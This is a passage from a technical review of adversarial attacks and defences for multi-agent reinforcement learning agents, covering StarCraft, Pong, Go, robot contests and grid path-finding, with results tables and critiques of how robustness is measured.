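Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, did include noise, but their main attack was a trained network that outputs perturbations, not PGD. They used it on MADDPG agents in two games with trained opponents. In keep-away, an agent tries to reach a landmark while an opponent tries to push it away. In physical deception, two teammates know which of two landmarks is the target and try to hide this from an opponent. The mean rewards were:

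| Game | Clean | Random noise | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away | −8.80 | −11.21 | −14.72 |
| Physical deception | 3.03 | 1.24 | −0.95 |

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, clipped to ±1.0, did 41% as much harm as the trained network in keep-away and 45% as much in physical deception. Most of the noise was well within the network's budget of 1.0, so random sign noise at the full budget might have come closer to matching the network.

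A budget of 1.0 is very large in these games. In another study, the team's average distance from the target in physical deception was 0.163 when there was no attack. The attack can therefore make a landmark appear several times farther away than it is, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of small perturbations.

The results are also hard to attribute to the attack alone, because Han and colleagues' agents were perturbed during training as well as play. A lower reward may partly reflect worse training, and the opponent could adapt to a perturbed victim. Every agent in their set-up has its own attacker, so the opponent's observations may have been perturbed too. The attacking network was also trained against a different set of agents, so one trained against these victims might have done more harm.

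When both players keep learning, their results against each other can hide a decline. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes two players that trained against each other without any attack. Each still won about half of their games, but one player's win rate against a random opponent fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. A tester who lets both players learn under attack therefore also needs to test the victim against a fixed outside opponent.

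Han and colleagues prove that when attackers can falsify the agents' observations, a game need not have a Nash equilibrium that holds from every starting state. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone. Their example has two agents and two states. The agents earn a reward for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. If an attacker can disguise each state as the other, no fixed pair of policies is best in both. The players may therefore have no stable outcome to learn, and the damage measured in such a game might depend on when the tester stops training.

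### Pong

In 2017, Huang and colleagues tested FGSM on several Atari games, including Pong, a table-tennis video game. DQN agents were especially vulnerable in Pong when the budget limited how much each pixel could change. Pong has two players, but the agents did not face a learned opponent. In single-player mode, the built-in opponent follows simple heuristics, according to *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018).

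Even this opponent can win every point against an agent under attack. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports scores for a Pong agent at ε = 0.008, where 21 is a perfect win and −21 a complete defeat. The agent scored 21 without an attack and 21 under random noise, but −21 under FGSM and between −21 and −20.8 under 10-step PGD. A better opponent could hardly have lowered the scores under FGSM and PGD, and we can't tell from them whether PGD is stronger than FGSM. In the paper's other three games, where the scores left room for a difference, FGSM did more harm than PGD in eight of 12 comparisons.

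A direct test would be fairly easy to run in the version of Pong used in *Does DQN really learn?* (2022), which lets a program control both paddles. In that paper, the standard DQN agent was much weaker than agents trained against earlier versions of themselves. A tester could perturb one player's observations, using a budget too small to make it lose every point, first against the built-in opponent and then against a self-trained one. The difference between the two drops in score would show how much more the self-trained opponent gained from the attack.

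### Replacing a player's actions

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues report in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that attacks on one agent reduced team reward by at least 33%, in a cooperative navigation task, and at most 89.6%, in StarCraft with scripted enemies. Each of their four strategies replaces the actions of one compromised agent, and its teammates then observe the true results. None of the strategies changes an observation, although the paper's recommendations mistakenly describe the attack as slightly perturbing the agent's observations.

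Their third task was physical deception, with a trained opponent. The table gives the team's average distance from the target, which was 0.163 without an attack, when the attacker had full access to the agents' policies:

| How the attacker chooses actions | 25% of steps attacked | Every step attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy, at random times | 0.225 | 0.540 |
| When the agent strongly prefers one action | 0.418 | 0.688 |
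| To make teammates change their behaviour most | 0.196 | 0.427 |
| To minimise team reward | 0.188 | 0.423 |

When the attacker could act at only a quarter of the steps, waiting until the policy strongly preferred one action increased the distance about four times as much as attacking at random times. An observation attacker could use the same rule, but it would then be attacking when the action is hardest to change.

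The two attackers that trained for longer-term effects did less harm than random actions. Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the third strategy in the table to errors in predicting the teammates' behaviour.

The trained opponent often failed to exploit the compromised agent's errors. In replays, the compromised agent left the decoy landmark, which revealed the target's location, but the opponent sometimes stood still. It had presumably trained against teams that rarely made this mistake, and might have learned to exploit it with further training against the compromised team.

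### Misleading the victim by behaviour

In many settings, an attacker can't change the victim's observations directly but can take part in the game. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to exploit fixed victims in contests between simulated robots. The victims had trained through self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each opponent trained for 20 million, without access to the victim's weights.

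In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The attacking blocker won 86%, although it never stood up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell or failed to advance. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a constant:

| Runner | Wins against normal blocker | Wins against attacking blocker |
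|---|---|---|
| Receives blocker's position | 53% | 14% |
| Receives a constant instead | 22% | 99% |

The runner could easily beat the attacking blocker when it could not observe the blocker, so the blocker had won by affecting the runner's observations, which were all accurate, rather than by getting in its way.

Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that acted randomly or did not move, which serve much the same purpose as a noise control. These opponents won less than 1% of games in the blocking and sumo contests, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victims there, but they won 30% to 50% of games in the penalty shoot-out. The method was less effective when the attacker had to stay on its feet. A robot that falls in sumo loses, so the attacking wrestler knelt in the centre. It beat one victim in 88% of games but did worse than normal opponents against two others.

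Training the victim further against one attacking opponent protected it from that opponent. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained victim and found another opponent that beat it, this time by physically interfering with it.

These results show that an agent trained by self-play can have serious weaknesses that normal opponents never expose, but they don't show that PGD would find those weaknesses. PGD searches close to a normal observation, and the fallen blocker's position may differ from a normal one by far more than any usual ε. A victim could therefore resist PGD and still lose to the fallen blocker, or the reverse.

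The constant in the second row is more directly relevant because it is a false observation. Against the normal blocker, it cut the runner's win rate from 53% to 22%. An attacker who could set those features freely could do at least that much harm against a trained opponent. However, the test didn't restrict the perturbation to a small budget, so it doesn't show what PGD could do at ε = 0.05.

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of attack to games between teams. The attacker controls one team, plays against a fixed victim team, and may see only some of the victims at any moment. It therefore trains a separate policy for each number of victims it might see. Against two victims, it would train three policies, for seeing none, one or both. Because some of these situations are rare, the method shares recorded experience between similar ones. During play, the attacker switches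 to the policy that matches the number of victims it can see.

Ma and colleagues tested this on two particle games, a predator-prey game and a related one with communication, and report that it outperformed Gleave and colleagues' method when observations were limited. Because the victims' policies are fixed, the attacker can treat them as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike PGD, it can then plan several steps ahead and doesn't need the victims' weights. However, it has to train by playing many games against them, while PGD needs no training.

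### Extra stones on a Go board

Gradient steps don't work for Go, because each point on the board is empty, black or white. Changing an input by 0.05 doesn't produce a legal position. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead searches for one or two extra stones that should make no difference to the game but cause a strong Go program to blunder.

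They define a stone as meaningless if adding it barely changes the chance of winning:

$$|V(s) - V(F(s,a))| \le \eta_{eq}.$$

Here $V$ is the chance of winning estimated by an examiner, a strong Go program that searches with 800 simulations per move. $F(s,a)$ is the board after adding stone $a$, with the same player to move. The added stones could also cause errors in the examiner's estimates, so Lan and colleagues make its search include the best move it found on the original board.

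Changing the program's move doesn't count as a success, since a position often has several good moves. The move must also be bad. If $s'$ is the altered board, and $a_s^*$ and $a_{s'}^*$ are the program's chosen moves on the two boards, an attack on the choice of move succeeds when

$$|Q(s,a_s^*) - V(s)| \le \eta_{\text{correct}} \quad \text{and} \quad |Q(s',a_{s'}^*) - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}.$$

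The program must play well on the original board and lose at least $\eta_{\text{adv}}$ in winning chances on the altered one, as evaluated by the examiner. This test is stricter than measuring the share of actions changed.

A board with 200 empty points has 39,800 ways to add one black and one white stone, and checking each with the examiner would be slow. Lan and colleagues' search was usually more than 100 times faster than trying them all. It succeeded over 90% of the time against neural networks choosing moves without looking ahead. Against KataGo with 50 simulations per move, the search found at least one position where two extra stones caused a losing move in 58% of the recorded games they used. Amateur players who checked the examples agreed that 90% of them led to an obviously inferior move.

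An opponent could not normally carry out this attack, because it would have to add stones of both colours at will. Lan and colleagues also judged the harm by the examiner's estimates, not by playing the games out against an opponent. Their results show that a superhuman player can be very sensitive to irrelevant details, which makes it more plausible that small perturbations could mislead other strong players. But the success rates don't apply to PGD. The extra stones are actually on the board, so when KataGo looks ahead, it explores the true consequences of its moves and can correct some of its network's errors. If an attacker instead falsified KataGo's observation of the board, KataGo would look ahead from a position that didn't exist, and further simulations might not help.

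## Experiments with hardened policies and with hidden weights

In most of the experiments so far, the victims had not been trained under attack and the attacker had their weights. A defender can change both conditions. Training agents under attack makes them much harder to fool with that attack, often with little loss of performance in normal play. Hiding the weights seems to protect them less, at least against an attacker who can watch the team and play many games against it.

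### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. An inner step computes false observations for the current policy, and an outer step adjusts the policy's weights θ to raise the return it earns with them:

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\tilde{o}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{o}_t).$$

Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, because the best attacker plans ahead over the whole game. Researchers usually approximate the solution with one or a few gradient steps on a loss such as cross-entropy. The policy then learns to resist that particular attack, so researchers have to test separately whether it resists stronger ones.

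The false observations can enter training at two points. If the agents act on them during practice games, the team experiences the results of its wrong actions and can learn to recover. Alternatively, the attacker can perturb some of the recorded observations from clean games just before the update. The agents then learn to act the same way when an observation is slightly off, but they never practise recovering from a mistake.

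A smoothness penalty is an extra term in the training loss that discourages the policy from changing its output when the observation changes slightly. ERNIE, a method from 2023, penalises the largest such change within the budget, which Lee and colleagues write as

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi(o+\delta),\, \pi(o)\big),$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the quantity that MAD maximises, and Zhang and colleagues' bound guarantees that the loss is small when a similar quantity is small. The penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so it makes bad actions as stable as good ones. It can also conflict with good play. A Marine can shoot an enemy at distance 5.9 but not at 6.2, and at ε = 0.05 an attacker can make either distance look like the other. A policy that responds identically to both has to give up some precision at the edge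 of its range.

### QMIX teams and the attacks they trained against

*Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* tested hardened teams on four small StarCraft maps, with every agent under attack at every step. The budget was 0.05 on 2s3z and 0.2 on the other maps. Two of the attackers are ATLA and PAAD, the trained networks from the earlier StarCraft comparison. Averaged over the four maps, the win rates were:

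| Training | No attack | FGSM | ATLA | PAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 1.3% | 61.3% | 0.5% |
| Against FGSM | 94.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 85.0% |
| Margin penalty, under FGSM | 83.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 84.0% |
| Against ATLA | 85.8% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 3.8% |
| Against PAAD | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.5% |

Training against FGSM or PAAD took teams from losing almost every game under attack to winning almost every one. Training against ATLA, the weakest attacker, gave almost no protection from the other two. The hardened teams trained for about twice as many steps as the ordinary ones, but the ordinary teams already won nearly every clean game, so extra practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

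The margin-penalty team on the map with three Marines a side won 97% of its games under FGSM but only 34% without an attack. It had trained under FGSM, so clean observations may have become unfamiliar. Mixing clean and perturbed observations in training should reduce this risk.

The ordinary QMIX team on 2s3z won 5% of its games with all five agents under attack at ε = 0.05, close to the 9.4% that Guo and colleagues reported for the same map, algorithm and budget. This supports the earlier guess that they too attacked the whole team.

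In 2026, Lee and colleagues ran a larger comparison on six maps. Their FGSM attack, as described earlier, perturbs only one random agent per step. Two other attacks, EGA and Wolfpack, leave observations alone and override agents' actions. Their own interaction-breaking attack changes both observations and actions. These are the average win rates over the six maps:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
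|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 74% | 68% | 40% | 6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 97% | 87% | 73% | 55% | 5% |
| ERNIE | 97% | 85% | 72% | 55% | 7% |
| Against ATLA | 97% | 91% | 68% | 63% | 11% |
| Against FGSM | 97% | 97% | 71% | 61% | 9% |
| Against Wolfpack | 98% | 89% | 92% | 92% | 14% |
| Against interaction-breaking | 99% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 86% |

FGSM training removed the damage from FGSM without worsening clean play. However, adding Gaussian noise to one agent's observation at each training step achieved more than half of that gain, and ERNIE did no better than the noise. ATLA training worked much better here than in 2023, perhaps because these teams trained about 25 times longer and only one agent was under attack at a time.

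The teams trained against Wolfpack had never received a false observation, yet they won 89% of their games under FGSM because they had learned to cope with wrong actions, whatever the cause. FGSM training seems to teach less of this. When Lee and colleagues disabled one random unit, FGSM-trained teams won 33% of their games, compared with 25% for ordinary teams and 80% for teams trained against the interaction-breaking attack. FGSM training probably works mainly by making each network keep the action it would choose from a clean observation, which doesn't help when a teammate is missing.

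FGSM training also offers little protection from an attacker who ignores the budget. Against the interaction-breaking attack, which sets many features to zero, the FGSM-trained QMIX teams won 9% of their games. FGSM-trained MAPPO teams won 29% on three of the maps, compared with 7% for ordinary MAPPO teams.

On SMACv2, where the battles vary, FGSM attacks still cut ordinary QMIX's average win rate from 54% to 33%, so memorising a fixed battle can't be the whole reason the StarCraft teams were fragile. FGSM-trained teams won 53% of battles without an attack and 56% with one.

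### Four robots on a grid

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, from May 2026, is one of the few studies to test hardened teams with PGD. Four agents cross an 8×8 grid to reach their goals within 64 steps. Each agent observes a 5×5 window around itself in three layers, which mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal, giving 75 features that are each 0 or 1. All agents use copies of one network.

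The ordinary policy was trained with PPO. The first hardened version, Adv-PPO, started from that policy and trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed observations, with 30% perturbed at ε = 0.15. Its training also included two smoothness penalties, one for the worst change within the budget and one for the change under random noise. The attacker computed the perturbed observations on a frozen copy of the ordinary policy. When the attacker instead used the policy being trained, that policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.

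The second hardened version adds a smoothing term called MACER. This term applies Gaussian noise to the observation several times, counts how often the policy picks each action, and penalises the policy if its action on the clean observation doesn't lead the count by a wide enough margin. The table gives the percentage of agents that reached their goals. The 21 tests are FGSM and PGD at five budgets each, plus 11 settings of sensor noise, in which the attacker adds Gaussian noise, flips features at random or blanks out layers. The last two columns give the lowest result from five PGD starts.

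| Policy | Clean | Mean of 21 tests | Worst of 21 | PGD, ε = 0.20 | PGD, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

Each test has 30 episodes, or 120 agents, so the differences in clean success amount to one or two agents and could easily be chance. Hardening clearly helps at ε = 0.30, but at ε = 0.20 Adv-PPO's advantage under PGD is only eight agents, little more than one standard error if the agents' results are independent.

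MACER raised the worst result in all three training runs, to 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. Each run continued training the same Adv-PPO policy for 50,000 steps, with more perturbed observations and a stronger incentive to explore. Some of the gain may come from these changes. Training the same Adv-PPO policy for 50,000 steps with the same settings but without the MACER term would separate their effect from MACER's.

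When a new policy learned to imitate Adv-PPO's recorded behaviour under the smoothing term, only 57.5% of its agents reached their goals on clean observations. Its actions led it into situations that Adv-PPO had never visited, so the recordings did not show what to do there. Applying MACER during play avoids this problem because the policy trains on the situations it reaches itself.

Smoothing also comes with a guarantee, but a small one. If a policy acts by taking a vote over many noisy copies of its observation, no perturbation shorter than

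$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the result. Here σ is the size of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning action's share of the votes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the MACER policy, $R$ averages 0.141 in Euclidean length. Spread evenly over 75 features, that is about 0.016 per feature, roughly a twelfth of the 0.20 budget in the PGD test. With σ = 0.10 and the study's 500 votes, $R$ can't exceed about 0.22 even for a perfectly stable policy. The guarantee also applies only if the agents vote, and voting lowered clean success to about 65%, so the deployed policy doesn't use it.

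Hardening barely reduces performance on clean observations in this task, but that may not hold in others. Every true feature here is 0 or 1, so at any ε below 0.5, rounding each feature to the nearest whole number would completely undo the gradient attacks. The study excludes such preprocessing in order to change only the training. Even without rounding, a policy can be both accurate and robust here because no two true observations can be confused at these budgets, which is not the case for the Marine at the edge of its range.

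### Defences that only hide the gradient

The study attributes the ordinary policy's 2.5% goal-reaching rate to a single FGSM step at ε = 0.20. At the same budget, 10-step PGD left 72.5% of agents reaching their goals, even from the worst of five starts. PGD should normally find a higher loss than FGSM, so it is odd that PGD was the weaker attack by 70 percentage points.

Repetition might explain why FGSM did more harm than PGD. If a robot and everything around it stay put, its next observation is the same, so FGSM computes the same perturbation and the robot repeats the same wrong action until time runs out. PGD's random start may produce a different action and free the robot, so PGD could do less harm even if it reaches a higher loss. Alternatively, the PGD search may have failed. Comparing the two attacks' losses would show which explanation is right.

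A hardened policy may still be vulnerable even when a search finds no attack. Suppose a defender multiplies all of a Marine's Q-values by 1,000. The highest value stays the highest, so the Marine plays exactly as before and the same false observations fool it. But a margin of 0.2 between the best two actions becomes 200, and a softmax then gives the second-best action a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't change the observations. The margin loss has no softmax, so an attack that uses it works as well as before.

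Training can have the same effect by accident. A policy can satisfy the MACER term most easily by becoming nearly certain of every action, and this happened within a few iterations when the term had a weight of 0.30 or more. The published policy was trained with a weight of 0.05 and a larger reward for varied actions.

Rounding also hides gradients, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. On the grid, it would remove the weakness itself. But if a defender rounded a Marine's health to the nearest tenth, an attacker could still raise it from 0.54 to 0.56, and the network would receive 0.6 instead of 0.5.

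Policies trained only against FGSM can look robust for another reason. In the worked example of the Marine that fires or retreats, a bend in the margin made FGSM overshoot, and training against FGSM favors networks with such bends.

Several tests can reveal hidden gradients:

- Repeat the attack with a loss that doesn't saturate, such as the margin loss.
- Compute perturbations on an undefended policy and try them on the hardened one. If they do more harm than perturbations from its own gradients, those gradients are misleading.
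- Run the random search that Carlini and colleagues recommend, which needs no gradient.

The five starts in the path-finding study are not enough, because if the gradient is zero everywhere, all five searches fail. The sensor-noise tests need no gradient, so the hardened policies' high average there is some evidence that they are truly more stable, but noise is a weak attack. The frozen ordinary policy would make the second test easy. Lee and colleagues tested their FGSM-trained teams with FGSM but not PGD, so the 97% may overstate how well those teams resist a longer search. The same tests would help with the SAJA experiments, where the defended predators lost less reward to PGD than to noise in most settings.

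### Why a perturbation carries over from a surrogate

According to Andam and colleagues, attackers usually obtain a surrogate by training a new policy in the same environment, imitating recorded observations and actions, or querying the victim directly.

Networks that learn the same task tend to respond to the same features in the same direction. For example, a victim and a surrogate must both learn to assign a high value to attacking a nearly dead enemy, so raising that enemy's apparent health lowers that value in both networks.

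The weighted sum shows how much agreement an attacker needs. Suppose all weights have the same size, and the surrogate has the right sign for a share $q$ of the features. Its perturbation then has

$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

times the effect of one computed with the true weights. With 75% of the signs right, the attacker keeps half the effect. Random sign noise typically has about a tenth of the full effect on 96 features, so a surrogate needs only 55% of the signs right to match it. With 16 features, noise has a quarter of the effect and the surrogate needs about 63%. Hidden weights should therefore matter more when observations are short, because a poor surrogate may be no better than noise.

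A surrogate can imitate the victim's actions perfectly and still have the wrong gradients. For example, a Marine's observation contains each enemy's distance and its horizontal and vertical position, from which a network could compute the distance. One network may rely on the distance feature and another on the positions. They act alike in every real battle, but perturbing the distance feature alone would change only the first network's actions. Recordings of normal play can't reveal this difference, because the distance always matches the positions.

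### A learned choice of victim and action

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* introduced AdapAM, which uses one surrogate per agent. Each surrogate learns to imitate its agent while a second network learns to tell the two apart by their observations and actions. At each time step, a separate attacking policy picks one victim and a target action for it. The attacker then uses the victim's surrogate to find a small perturbation that makes the victim take that action.

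The attacking policy learns by reinforcement learning, with the team's losses as its reward, so it can plan several steps ahead. According to the published algorithm, it trains by sending perturbed observations to the real team. A harmful target therefore brings little reward if the perturbation fails to induce it, and the policy can learn to choose targets that are harmful and achievable. Lin and colleagues had to approximate this effect with a penalty.

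Only the weights and the training method are hidden in the setting the paper calls "strict black-box". The attacker needs recordings of the agents' observations and actions, the full state of the game at every step, the rewards, and enough games against the team to train a policy. The threat model also lets the attacker control a victim's actions directly while practising.

The tests covered eight environments: four StarCraft maps, two football scenarios and two particle games. These are the win rates of ordinary QMIX teams where the game has a winner, with the attack active at every step:

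| Environment | Clean | AdapAM | Perturbing all agents | Lin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z (9 agents) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 8 Marines | 100% | 0% | 6% | 32% |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 43% |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 94% | 28% | 23% | 47% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The other two baselines were an attack that picks its victims by differential evolution, as RTCA does, and one that directly controls a fixed agent's actions. AdapAM did more harm than both in all eight environments, even though it only falsifies the observation of one well-chosen agent per step, while the second baseline has full control of its agent.

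The attack on all agents is harder to interpret because the paper credits it to Guo and colleagues, who used FGSM, but describes it as random perturbation. If the description is right, random noise was almost as harmful as AdapAM in the smaller games and more harmful in the two largest. But this attack changed every agent's observation, and its largest change to any feature averaged 0.35 over the eight environments, compared with 0.14 for AdapAM.

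AdapAM was nearly as effective against teams hardened with ROMANCE, a method that trains agents against varied attacks on their actions. On the map with eight Marines, a hardened team that won 94% of its clean games also lost every game under AdapAM. This may be weak evidence about the defence, because AdapAM looks for the smallest perturbation that induces its chosen action rather than always using all of a fixed ε. If the hardened network were harder to fool, the perturbations would be larger but could still succeed. The paper gives perturbation sizes only for the ordinary teams.

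AdapAM was never run with the victims' real networks in place of the surrogates, so none of the tests show how much hiding the weights weakens the attack.

### An attacker who never sees an action

Andam and colleagues argue that access to the weights is often unrealistic, and that stealing them would itself count as a successful attack. Their assumptions are much weaker than AdapAM's. Their attacker can read and slightly alter the agents' observations, but has no access to actions, rewards or the policy, and doesn't build a surrogate policy.

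Their Align attack uses the fact that teammates' observations overlap. A network $f$ learns to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the observations of all the others, $o_{-i}$. The attacker then runs 10 steps of PGD to maximise the average prediction error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(f(o_{-i}) - o_i\big)^2,$$

by perturbing every agent's observation within ε. The result is a set of observations that disagree with one another. Two Marines that should attack the same weak enemy might each receive a different answer about which enemy is weakest. To attack only some agents, the attacker picks those whose observations $f$ predicts best, on the assumption that they are the ones working together.

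The attack takes its gradient from the prediction network, so it runs PGD without any victim's gradient. It is designed to cause disagreement rather than harmful actions, and should do little damage if agents can succeed without coordinating.

A second attack needs no observations. It gives each agent a fixed pattern of plus and minus ε, chosen so that the patterns are orthogonal to one another. Random sign noise could produce any of these patterns, and two random patterns over 64 features are already nearly orthogonal. If the patterns stay the same during a game, any advantage over sign noise that changes at every step may therefore come from pushing each agent in a constant direction.

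Andam and colleagues tested the attacks in 22 environments: 10 foraging games, six StarCraft battles and a set of warehouse tasks with four robots. The victims trained with QMIX or MAPPO. The attacker usually collects 5,000 time steps of observations, but they report significant damage with as few as 1,000, where earlier methods needed millions. The intruder still has to read and rewrite several agents' observations in real time.

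They include a white-box attack to estimate the most damage possible, and use it to choose the budget ε. They consider it pointless to test budgets at which random noise does more harm than the white-box attack. Leaving out those budgets is sensible for ranking their own methods, but it means readers can't tell from the results how often gradients gave no advantage.

### What white-box tests say about risk in use

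A perfect white-box attack would do at least as much harm as any attack with the same victims and budget but less information, though real white-box attacks can do much less. On the map with eight Marines, the team still won 32% of its games under the attack that Lin and colleagues designed for an attacker with the weights, but won none under AdapAM. A tester who had perturbed only one fixed agent would have underestimated the harm an attacker without the weights could do.

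AdapAM also needs considerable access, and someone who can read the state of a running system and practise against it for many games may be able to get the weights as well. Hiding the weights is likely to be a better defence when the policy runs on a protected server and outsiders can observe only part of what the agents do.

To measure how much knowing the weights helps an attacker, a tester could run the same attack three times with the same victims, target actions and ε. The first run would use the true network, the second a surrogate trained from recordings, and the third random sign noise. If the surrogate run did nearly as much damage as the first, hiding the weights would give little protection. If all three did similar damage, even faulty sensors would put the team at risk.
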